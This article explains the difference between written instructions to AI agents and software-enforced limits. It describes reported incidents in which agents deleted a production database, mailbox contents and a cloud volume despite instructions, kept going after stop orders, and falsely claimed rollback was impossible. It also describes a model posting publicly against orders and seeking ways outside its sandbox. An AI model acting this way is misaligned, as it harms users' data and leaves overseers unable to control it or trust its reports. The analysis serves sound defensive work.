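# Natural-language instructions to AI agents and enforced limits

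## How an instruction reaches an agent, and where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing actions that software then carries out. An instruction is a sentence in ordinary language that tells the agent what to do or leave alone, such as "Don't touch the production database." People give agents work that used to need an engineer, such as repairing a program or tidying a company's records, and they often set limits on that work by stating them, as they would for a colleague. An enforced limit is a restriction that software or infrastructure outside the model applies whatever the model decides, such as a database account with no right to delete anything. The instruction and the restricted account can serve the same purpose, but they act at different points in the system.

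Production is the live system and data that customers depend on, such as the shop that takes orders and the record of who has paid. Most teams also keep copies for testing, and they call the copy that most resembles production staging. A mistake in staging may waste an afternoon, but the same command sent to production can destroy real orders. The two commands may look identical on the screen, since sometimes only the database address differs. A code freeze is a period in which a team agrees not to change the running software, for instance before a holiday sale. Some teams enforce the freeze with a lock on their release system, while others rely on everyone remembering it.

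### From the typed sentence to the database

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a report shows the wrong customer totals, and adds "don't touch the production database". The developer types this into a harness, the program that assembles the model's input and receives and executes the model's requests. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system among the eleven, has roughly 100 lines of code built around one repeating loop, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines.

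The harness places the developer's sentence in the context, which is all the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. The system prompt, a standing text from whoever built the product, usually comes first, often with a rule file from the project folder. The results of the agent's own actions are added later. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a context as a time-ordered sequence of messages, each with a rank that depends on its source. It adds that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data, because the same email can be harmless information in one context and amount to an order in another. Markers show the model where each message came from, but the developer's prohibition and a page of error logs still reach it as parts of one long text. In a long session the harness may replace older text with a summary, a step called compaction, and the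 model then sees only the summary's version of the prohibition.

The model generates more text from this text. It cannot open a file or connect to a database itself, but it can write a tool call, a structured request that names an action and its details, such as "run this query" followed by the query. Anthropic's developer documentation describes each call as a round trip in which the model writes a request, the application executes it and returns the result, and the model continues. OpenAI's guide to function calling describes the same division of work, with the application's code running between the model's request and its final answer. Some tools run on the vendor's own servers, as Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains, but the model still only makes the request.

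The harness then executes the call, unless its settings forbid it. To reach the database, the harness presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves the caller's identity. The database checks what the account linked to that credential is allowed to do, then runs the query or refuses it. Either way, the harness adds the outcome to the context and the loop repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the task is done.

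The prohibition played a part in only one of these steps, the model's generation of the call. A harness with no further settings passes the prohibition to the model but never checks the call against it. The database receives only a query and a credential, and could not apply the prohibition even if it received it.

### Why the sentence gives a tendency

A language model writes text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece from everything in the context, and software picks one. Adding "don't touch the production database" to the context makes calls that write to production less likely, and makes calls that read from staging, or a question to the developer, more likely. With a capable model the shift can be very large, so the instruction is worth including.

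It does not bring the probability of a forbidden call to zero, and small probabilities accumulate. Take an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the rule on each occasion when it could, and treat the occasions as independent. Over a thousand occasions the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. (The one in a thousand is there only for the arithmetic; real rates vary a great deal with the model and the rule.)

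A model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on examples of requests carried out well and reward attempts that satisfy the request. They also train it to rank its sources of instruction. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's ranking, which puts system messages from the model's provider first, then messages from the developer who built the application, then the user's messages, and last the results of tools, which count as untrusted.

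They define it as a narrowing of choices. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions at rank i allow. Going down the ranks, Bᵢ is the overlap of Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ if they overlap. Otherwise, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, and Bᵢ equals Bᵢ₋₁. In the running example, the user's prohibition removes every response that touches production. If a log file later contains the line "clear the customers table before retrying", no remaining response satisfies it, so a model that follows the scheme ignores the line and obeys the prohibition.

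The ranking helps less when both instructions come from the same person. "Fix the customer totals" and "don't touch the production database" are both user messages, so if the only repair the model can find involves changing production, the ranking does not determine which one the model should follow. The model has to judge what the developer meant, and it can judge wrongly. A person would probably stop and ask, and a well-trained model often will too.

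Training can make a model better at following higher-ranked rules. Guo and colleagues had one model write messages designed to make a second model, GPT-5-Mini, break such a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A short program checked each answer, and the training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the rule. Its average robustness across 16 sets of tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. On conflicts between system and developer messages, the score stayed at 86 percent. Some failures therefore remained even though the training targeted this problem directly. Many of these tests involve deliberate attacks, so the remaining failure rate does not measure how often an agent will break a plain request in a friendly session.

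*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models without attacks, on 853 tasks with openly conflicting instructions. The instructions had numbered priorities, with up to 12 levels, and an explicit rule for deciding which one wins. The frontier models of spring 2026 passed about 40 percent of the tasks. The scoring was strict, since one missed instruction failed the whole task, and 12 levels is more than most people will ever set up. Changing only the format of the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by more than 8 percent, which may matter more for ordinary use. Because a model interprets the priorities as text, their format can affect the result, as it would not in a program that compares two numbers.

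*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) locates one kind of failure inside the model, which can give a lower-ranked request more weight than the privileged instruction it contradicts. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of its published rules for model behaviour, gives four reasons why its models do not yet fully follow those rules. Training can lag behind the latest version of the rules, it can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them, and it can never cover every situation that arises in use. A model may also give right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Better training can reduce the first two problems, but the third looks permanent because there is no complete list of the situations in which people use agents.

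### The same prohibition as a missing permission

An administrator can express part of the developer's wish in a form that the database does consult. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, two lines are enough:

```sql
CREATE ROLE report_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO report_agent;
```

The first line creates a role, which is an account with its own list of rights. The second gives it the right to read the customers table. The administrator has granted nothing else on that table, and in particular no right to delete from it. Now suppose the agent, for whatever reason, sends this:

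```sql
DELETE FROM customers;
```

Without a condition, the command removes every row in the table. If the developer relied on the sentence, and the harness connects through an account that may delete rows, the database checks the account's rights, removes the rows as a normal operation and reports how many it removed. If the harness connects as `report_agent`, which has no right to delete, the same check fails and the database returns "permission denied for table customers" without removing any rows.

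The database's own code checks the account's rights before carrying out a command, so it refuses a forbidden command whether the model lost track of the instruction, mistook production for staging, or followed a malicious line in a web page. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls this kind of check hard enforcement and reliance on a written instruction soft enforcement, or, less formally, "Pretty Please" policy. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing, which she attributes to the use of soft enforcement where hard enforcement was available.

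The role also has gaps. It restricts only the account the agent is using, so if the agent can read a configuration file that holds an administrator's password, it can connect with that instead, and the database will treat it as the administrator. An agent whose role lets it update rows but not delete them could still blank out every name and address in the table. "Don't touch" was also broader than "don't delete", and the developer may have meant that the agent should not run a heavy query that slows the shop down, which read access still allows.

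Telling an agent not to delete something is still useful when it lacks permission to do so. Baracaldo accepts describing the desired behaviour in a prompt to guide the model, and objects only to treating that description as enforcement. An agent that doesn't know the rule may try the deletion, get an error and look for a way around it, because the error is now part of its context and the task is still unfinished. If the prompt states the rule, the agent is more likely to stop at the error and report it.

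### The execution boundary

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) calls the point between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened" the execution boundary, and describes it as "the only place enforcement is possible". Before that point there is only text, which a developer can influence but not control, and after it the rows in the example have already been deleted. Three pieces of software in the example sit between the tool call and its effect, and each can block the call.

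The harness is the first place an action can be stopped. Before executing a tool call, it can compare the call with stated patterns or pass it to a separate checking program. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Text in the prompt or the rule file influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the harness allows. The harness's check has a weakness that the database's check lacks, because it mostly examines the wording of a command, and the same program can often run under a different wording. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule against a shell command is not a security boundary around the program it names.

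The operating system can stop an action next, if someone has set up a sandbox, which restricts a program to the files and network addresses on a list. The harness's rules check a command before it starts, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits as the command runs, whatever the command does, according to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code. Teaching slides from UT Austin divide the user's choice into two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and assign the first to the sandbox. In the comparison by Barbaste and colleagues, which covers releases up to July 2026, four of the eleven harnesses have no sandbox, and in Claude Code the user has to switch it on.

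The last place to stop an action is the target system, in this example the database with its roles. It is the only one of the three places that can also stop calls arriving by another route, such as from a script the agent wrote earlier and left running overnight.

Lee and Lee measured what a check at the boundary adds, looking at exposed data rather than deletions. Their tool returned trade certificates containing names that the agreement required someone to anonymise. The protected names reached the text bound for the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt stated this duty, and in none of 105 when a gateway applied it to the tool's output. No model ran in this part of the experiment, so the first figure reflects the design of the system, which had nothing in place to remove the names. In a more informative test, the researchers put nine model configurations behind the same gateway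 and tried to coax the names out of them. With the duty only in the prompt, three configurations never repeated a protected name in an answer, while the weakest repeated one in 47 of 60 trials. When the gateway applied the duty, no configuration repeated a protected name.

Lee and Lee cite a test of a proxy, a program placed between agents and their tools. When a prompt was the only restraint, agents called unauthorized tools at rates of 48.5 to 68.5 percent. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered the rates to between 4 and 37 percent, and a proxy that hid unauthorized tools lowered them to zero.

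The gateway failed on a harder set of documents, where protected names appeared in free text or scanned attachments instead of their labelled fields. The names got through in all seven cases the researchers could score. The rule covered only named fields, so the gateway could not detect the same name in a remark at the foot of a certificate.

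## Cases in which agents broke or overran their instructions

Between July 2025 and July 2026, three users and one AI company described agents that deleted or published something after an instruction that seemed to rule it out. These agents were working on a live database, a personal mailbox, a company's cloud storage and an internal research project, whereas Lee and Lee ran their trials on prepared documents. The evidence is uneven because some facts come from both the user and the company whose system ran the command, others only from the user, and a few only from a message the agent wrote afterwards.

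### Replit's code freeze, July 2025

Replit is a platform for "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an agent in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, spent more than a week building an app on Replit and posted about it as he went. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. On 18 July 2025 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze.

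Outsiders cannot check exactly what Lemkin told Replit's agent because, as The Stack points out, he did not publish his precise prompts or the full sequence of events. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports an instruction not to change any code without permission, SFist (2025) reports clear instructions to pause all code changes, and Fortune uses the phrase "code and action freeze". It is also unclear how far back in the session he gave the instruction, and what his well-known eleven warnings in capital letters were about. SaaStr's own account says the warnings were about the code freeze. The Register, however, quotes him on them straight after describing another fault, a 4,000-record database of fictional people that the agent had created, so he may have been forbidding invented data.

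The agent's access is much better documented. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit at that time used the same database for preview, testing and production. SaaStr says its team had never imagined that the preview and development databases were the same. Any command the agent ran while experimenting could therefore reach the live records. The agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said this should never be possible. The usual explanation, that the agent "panicked" when its queries returned no results, comes only from the agent's own messages.

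The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Lemkin later said that the data were real but the app was only a demo, and that the lasting loss was around 100 hours of his time, heise online reports.

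On 20 July, with the data restored, Lemkin tried again to impose a freeze. He posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and said the agent broke this freeze too within seconds of the post.

Within days, Replit announced that new apps would get separate development and production databases, with the agent confined to development by default. The company also promised to make restoring easier, give the agent better access to documentation, and add a planning-only mode in which a user could discuss the project without the agent changing it. The database separation was in beta that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, and Replit's current documentation lists production as a separate database.

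Separate databases would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had still ignored the freeze, because it could not have reached the live records. They would not have enforced the freeze itself, which applied to code. Enforcing that requires removing the agent's ability to change files while the freeze lasts. A planning-only mode does this if someone switches it on, though SaaStr doubted that it would amount to a true code freeze. Baracaldo diagnosed the Replit case as soft enforcement where hard enforcement was available. That diagnosis fits the database better than the code because, by Lemkin's account, Replit had no hard-enforced code freeze in July 2025.

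### A mailbox and a missing "wait", February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran the agent program OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. It was already archiving old email from some of her accounts when she gave it another inbox. She asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to". She later shortened this in a post to "confirm before acting", which is the version most people know. The original is stricter, since she asked for suggestions and forbade any action until she told it to act.

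The agent deleted more than 200 emails from Yue's primary inbox, TechBriefly (2026) reports. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue published screenshots of the exchange, which the software developer Willison describes on his weblog. At 6:00 PM she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

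Because of the screenshots, this case has the best record of what the user typed. The cause is less certain. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary omitted her instruction. That is plausible, and the saved summary, if OpenClaw kept one, would show whether she is right. But it does not explain why the agent continued after her three orders to stop, which she sent once the deletions had begun. The harness may have added those orders to the context late, or the model may have read them and carried on, and the screenshots alone do not show which happened.

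This request would have been easy to enforce with a read-only login to that inbox. Suggesting what to delete requires only reading, so the login would have allowed the whole task and blocked every deletion. Yue would have needed a separate login for the other accounts, where the agent was supposed to archive mail. Ending the program finally stopped the agent, and that works regardless of what is in the model's context. A button on her phone that ended the program would have saved her the run, and probably some of the email.

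### PocketOS and the Railway token, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data on a volume, a block of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

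Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch and set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. To do that, it needed an API token, a credential that lets a program send commands to Railway's systems, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not known that it could also delete volumes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says instead that PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure. The two accounts could both be true, because the task may have been in staging while the token gave the agent access to production.

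Crane says the agent broke explicit safety rules. He quotes them only from a message the agent wrote after the deletion, though he says the message is consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. The message contains two rules. One is a profane order, in capitals, never to guess. The other is "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", with a forced push and a hard reset as examples and an exception for when "the user explicitly requests them".

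Git is a program that records successive versions of source code. A forced push can overwrite a project's shared history, and a hard reset discards unsaved changes. The agent's command was a web request to a hosting company, not a git command, so it did not break the second rule as written. A careful employee would still have understood the rule's purpose and applied it to a whole database. The agent reasoned the same way in its message, calling the deletion far worse than a forced push, but it made this argument after the event. Press reports often left out the word "git". Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* describes a safeguard against "destructive" or "irreversible" actions without explicit permission, which is a broader rule than the one the agent quoted. Crane also drops the word later in his own post, where he describes a rule against destructive operations.

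The order never to guess fits what the agent did better, but it was hard to apply because the model has to recognise that it is guessing. If the agent's message is right, the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume and assumed that deleting it would affect only staging. An agent with that belief could also have broken "don't touch production", because it would not have thought the rule applied.

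A few days later, Railway engineer Abdelwahab gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the command, the token found on the user's machine and the immediate deletion. The accounts differ on whether a token's access can be limited. Crane claims that it cannot and that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has full access. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and says project tokens can be limited to a single environment such as staging. This token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

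Both can be partly right. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token, which differ in where they apply. He mentions no way to restrict a token to a single operation, such as changing domains, which was one of the things Crane wanted. A token limited to staging would have saved the production volume, but one limited to the production project, where the customers' web addresses presumably were, might not have.

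Reports also differ on recovery, mostly because they appeared on different days. When Crane wrote his first post, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway could not say whether it could recover anything. The volume's backups had disappeared with it, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy. The rental firms' customers were arriving to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

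Railway restored the data a day or two later. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem, which Cooper confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Accounts that call the loss permanent are therefore out of date, although the deletion did disrupt the weekend.

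Several limits that did not depend on the wording of a rule could have stopped the deletion or made it harmless. A sandbox that hid the unrelated file containing the token would have prevented the agent from sending the request. A token with narrower rights would also have been enough. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, during which a user could undo them, but the older API route the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

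Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Anonymous commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed out that an "are you sure?" reply from the API would not be enough, because an agent trying to delete the volume would answer yes.

Crane and Railway both had something to defend. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and said little about his own decision to leave a token in a file. Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's other tools for agents. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor, which makes the harness, or Anthropic, which makes the model. Crane and Railway agree on the facts that matter most here, that the token was broad and the deletion was immediate.

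### A public post from an internal test, July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported a case involving its own model in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The model, built for long-running tasks, was in limited internal use when it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions, then restored limited access.

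One of the failures happened during an evaluation on a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's directions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model found a real improvement and followed the benchmark's directions, submitting it publicly on GitHub.

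Under the ranking that Guo and colleagues describe, the model should have followed the order to use Slack over the directions, because the order came from the people in charge of the task and the directions came with the material the model was working on. The directions were routine guidance for ordinary participants, and nothing in the case suggests an attack.

Nobody lost any data, but publishing something is also hard to reverse, since others can copy it before anyone takes it down. The obvious limit would have been a network rule that let the agent reach Slack but not GitHub. OpenAI did have a sandbox, though, and presents the case as an example of a persistent model exposing weaknesses in its environment. According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped at such a barrier and handed control back to the user, while this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside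 the sandbox. An enforced limit with a gap may therefore hold for years against programs that stop at the first error, but fail once a program keeps trying.

OpenAI is the only source for this account, and no outsider has published the session, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own model. OpenAI also reports in the same post that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one run of the model through a task) and that further training helped. It does not say that forgetting caused the GitHub post.

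### What an agent's confession is worth

Both deletions of company data became famous partly because of the agents' apologies. Replit's agent wrote of "a catastrophic failure on my part". Crane put his agent's written confession in the title of his post and presented it as the agent "on the record". According to Tom's Hardware, Yue's agent told her she had the "right to be upset".

When a user asks why an agent broke its instructions, the model generates a confession from its context, like any other message. The context contains the instructions, the command, its result and messages from an upset user, so a likely continuation is an apology that lists the broken rules and gives a motive. The model generates this reply without using any record of the computation that produced the earlier command. If the harness kept the notes the model wrote while working, the model can draw on them, but it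 can just as easily fill a gap with something that only sounds right.

Parts of an agent's confession can be checked. Crane could compare the rules the PocketOS agent quoted with his rule file, and its description of the command with Railway's records. The agent's statement that it had mistaken the volume for a staging volume is harder to check. It may be true, and it would explain an otherwise strange repair, but a model given only the transcript could have written the same sentence. Futurism warned early on that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it depends heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

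The confessions also contain errors. In the message that Dhaka Stream quotes, Replit's agent said it had deleted "the entire codebase", although the reported loss was the database. It also insisted that rollback was impossible, but rollback worked. The agent at PocketOS wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, which is an overstatement as applied to a rule about git commands. Each error made the agent look worse, which suggests that a self-accusing tone is not evidence of accuracy.

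Replit's agent used the word "panicked" in a chat. SaaStr's account then gave the word, in quotation marks, as the cause of the deletion, and news reports repeated it. Replit could confirm that the database was shared and change that, but "panicked" doesn't identify anything an engineer could repair. Lemkin drew a similar lesson about the rollback, telling Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim instead of relying on it.

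Logs provide better evidence. They can show which instruction was in the context when the model chose the command, which credential the harness used and what the target system did. If the log includes the full context, an engineer can restore it to the moment before the deletion and run the model from there a few hundred times on a disposable copy of the system, with and without the rule. If, to use invented figures, the deletion occurs in 3 percent of runs with the rule and 40 percent without it, the rule had a strong effect and the user was unlucky. If the rates are the same, the rule had no effect. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the Replit, OpenClaw or PocketOS case, so explanations of why those agents acted as they did, including the agents' own, remain guesses.

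An agent's apology also doesn't reliably predict what it will do next. The apology adds text to the agent's context, which may make a repeat somewhat less likely while it stays there. By 18 July, Replit's agent had admitted violating Lemkin's "explicit trust and instructions", and by his account it broke his next freeze on 20 July.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

A failure rate needs two numbers: how often an agent broke an instruction, and how often it had the chance to. The publicised cases supply a few examples of the first and nothing at all about the second. Suppose agents around the world complete ten million sessions a month in which someone has forbidden something. If they break the prohibition once in a million sessions, that makes ten failures a month. If they break it once in a thousand, it makes ten thousand. A reader who sees one dramatic story every few months could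 be living in either world. (The session count is made up, and only the arithmetic matters.)

The publicly reported cases are also unrepresentative. Lemkin is an investor who was already posting about his project, Yue works on AI alignment, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. People have little reason to post about an agent that obeyed "don't delete anything", and Yue's weeks of success with the test inbox are public only because of the later failure. Failures can go unreported too, since a company that restores its data before customers notice may prefer to keep quiet, and many small violations probably end with a developer clicking "undo". The true rate of violations could be far higher or far lower than the headlines suggest.

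Crane's post collects earlier complaints about Cursor. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. Crane also reports that a member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode. Enforced limits are software, so they can be faulty too. Crane concludes that "the pattern is clear". His list is good evidence that such failures recur, but not that Cursor fails more often than its competitors, because a tool with more users will draw more complaints even if its failure rate is the same.

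Lemkin's agent ran on models from 2025 and Crane's on one from early 2026, in different harnesses and with different rules. Even a complete count of one agent's successes and failures would be weak evidence of how a newer model would behave in another harness. To learn how often agents comply, researchers have to give many agents the same kind of instruction and record whether they follow it each time it applies.

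## Why people take a stated rule for a setting

Lemkin, Yue and Crane each relied on an instruction to stop an action that it could not block. Yue works on AI alignment, so ignorance of how language models work can't be the whole explanation. Nobody appears to have measured how many users believe that a stated rule blocks anything. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people a rule file that forbids deleting a table and asking what would happen if the model issued the delete command anyway. Until someone does, explanations have to draw on research into related questions, the design of the products, and what a few users have written.

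In the closest study, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood their agent's behaviour. Almost half of the interviewees, however, described partial or no understanding, and one claimed to understand only the output and "observable things". Enforcement is hard to observe, because a folder that the agent left alone looks the same whether a permission protected it or the model followed a written instruction. The survey respondents were volunteers who rated themselves, so the 73 percent measures how confident they were rather than how much they knew.

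### One text box for asking and configuring

In most older software, a request and a setting look different. Someone who wants to lock a spreadsheet cell uses a menu, and wouldn't expect typing "do not edit" in the next cell to lock it. In an agent's chat box, requests and settings look the same. If a developer types "make the app use the staging database", the agent may edit a configuration file so that the app connects to staging from then on. If the developer then types "don't touch production" into the same box, the reply looks similar, but no setting has changed.

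For days before he asked for a freeze, Lemkin had seen typed sentences produce software. On 12 July 2025, six days before he reported the deletion, he wrote that a person could build an app by "imagining it in a prompt", according to The Register. He described building, testing and release to production as "one seamless flow". It would have been natural for him to expect a typed request for a freeze to work the same way.

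The chat box also accepts everything. A conventional program shows an error when it can't carry out a command, so the user knows that nothing happened. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) studied people using language models to get help with programs such as Excel. Four of the 16 participants felt confident about writing their own prompts because the model would take any input, and one said it "was accepting anything I typed". The study used older models and did not involve prohibitions, so it supports only part of the explanation. The rest is a strong inference from how the interface works.

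### A reply that sounds like a promise

An agent told not to do something often replies with something like "Understood, I won't touch production." A colleague who said this would be making a commitment. They would remember it and be embarrassed to break it, and they would probably have objected if they couldn't keep it. The agent's reply, like its later apologies, only adds text to its context.

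People respond socially to machines even when they know the machines are not people. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed a series of experiments on this in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). In one, people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different one, as if to avoid hurting its feelings. These were desktop machines with simple scripted text. A user can therefore know that an agent is software and still take "understood" as a promise, although the experiments did not test whether people rely on a computer's promises.

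Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), watched people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot's prompts and found that they brought expectations from instructing other people. *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (2023), written for physics teachers, warns that conversational habits can make it harder to use these models efficiently. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues when it describes the accessibility of natural language as partly an illusion.

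These findings mostly no longer apply, because models have become much better at following ordinary requests. That improvement may have strengthened the belief that a stated rule is a setting, since a user who addresses a model like a colleague now usually gets what they asked for. In 2023 the same user often got a poor result and learned to be wary.

*From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) found that users see a coding agent as both a tool and a partner. It suggests that people who think they know less than the agent tend to treat it as an expert partner, while people who think they know more tend to treat it as a tool or a junior. If so, the users least able to check an agent's work are also the most likely to believe what it tells them. Lemkin expressed both views in one post, quoted by The Stack, writing that he understood Replit was a tool "with flaws like every tool" and then asking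 how anyone could use it if it "ignores all orders".

An agent can also correctly acknowledge that an action is unsafe just before taking it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent reasoned that a command giving every user full access to a file was insecure and recommended a version restricted to the owner, then ran the insecure one. Another, using Claude Sonnet 4, noted a safety concern about creating a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition but went ahead because the user had asked for it. The researchers were looking for failures and used models from 2025, so these examples are weak evidence of how often this happens now. In both examples the agent recognised the risk itself, whereas the "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" complaint about Cursor involved a user's order.

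### Quiet days

After acknowledging a rule, an agent usually follows it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that coding agents followed written instructions more often than not in the cases where it could check their work. A user with a good agent may go weeks without seeing a violation and conclude that the rule is working.

Weeks without a violation are weak evidence that software enforces a rule. Suppose a user starts out thinking it equally likely that software enforces the rule and that the model is merely following it. Suppose also, for illustration, that the model has a 99 percent chance of following an unenforced rule on any given day. After 30 days without a violation, the probability that software enforces the rule is 1/(1 + 0.99^30), or about 57 percent. The user's estimate should barely change because a month without violations is likely under either explanation. The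 evidence is even weaker if the agent seldom had a reason to do what the rule forbids.

A month in which the model followed the rule is good evidence that it tends to follow it, and it is reasonable to expect the same tomorrow. But people are mistaken when they treat that record as evidence of what would happen if the model issued a forbidden call.

Salerno and colleagues found that good experiences reduce attention. In their survey, 31.8 percent of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Yue's weeks of success with a test inbox fit the same pattern. None of this shows that people came to believe in a limit that wasn't there,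 since they may have decided the risk was small.

SaaStr's account of the Replit deletion recommends strict separation of production data, but it also advises that agents should "earn expanded access through demonstrated reliability". New employees earn trust this way, and an agent's record is a sensible basis for deciding how much review its code needs. It is a poor basis for giving the agent permission to delete production data, because a period without incidents doesn't show that anything prevents one.

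### A file called "rules", and no message about enforcement

Cursor, Windsurf, Trae and Qoder, four AI coding tools, call their files of standing instructions "rules". A rule in a firewall or an email filter is a condition that the software applies to every case, but in these tools it is text that the software adds to the model's context. Amazon's Kiro calls the same mechanism "steering", which is closer to what it does. Even researchers can use "rule" in the firewall sense. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, write that these tools let developers define rules "that the AI IDEs must follow", although their own survey includes developers whose tools often ignored the rules. The name plausibly affects what users expect, but nobody seems to have tested whether Kiro's users expect less from their files than Cursor's do.

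Someone who saves a rule file gets no feedback about whether the rules are enforced. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argues in *The Design of Everyday Things* that people need feedback to tell whether an action has worked. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) calls Claude Code's rule file a "write-only channel" because it lacks this feedback. When a harness loads the file, it could report that a permission setting covers two of the fourteen prohibitions and that the model will interpret the other twelve. Without such a message, a user who mistakes a rule for a setting sees nothing to correct the mistake until something breaks.

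Some users devise their own ways to check that an agent still has its instructions. One developer in the survey by Cai and colleagues put a particular form of address in the rules, so that if the agent stopped using it, the developer would know the context had lost important instructions. This check can't show whether anything enforces the rules.

### Answering an error with another prohibition

Cai and colleagues collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects and surveyed 99 practitioners. Of the practitioners, 77.8 percent chose correcting the AI's errors as a reason they change a rule file, and 48.5 percent said they add rules only when the AI makes a mistake. According to the paper's abstract, developers typically make these corrections by adding new prohibitions. Ghimire and Damian (2026) repeat this when summarizing the study in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*

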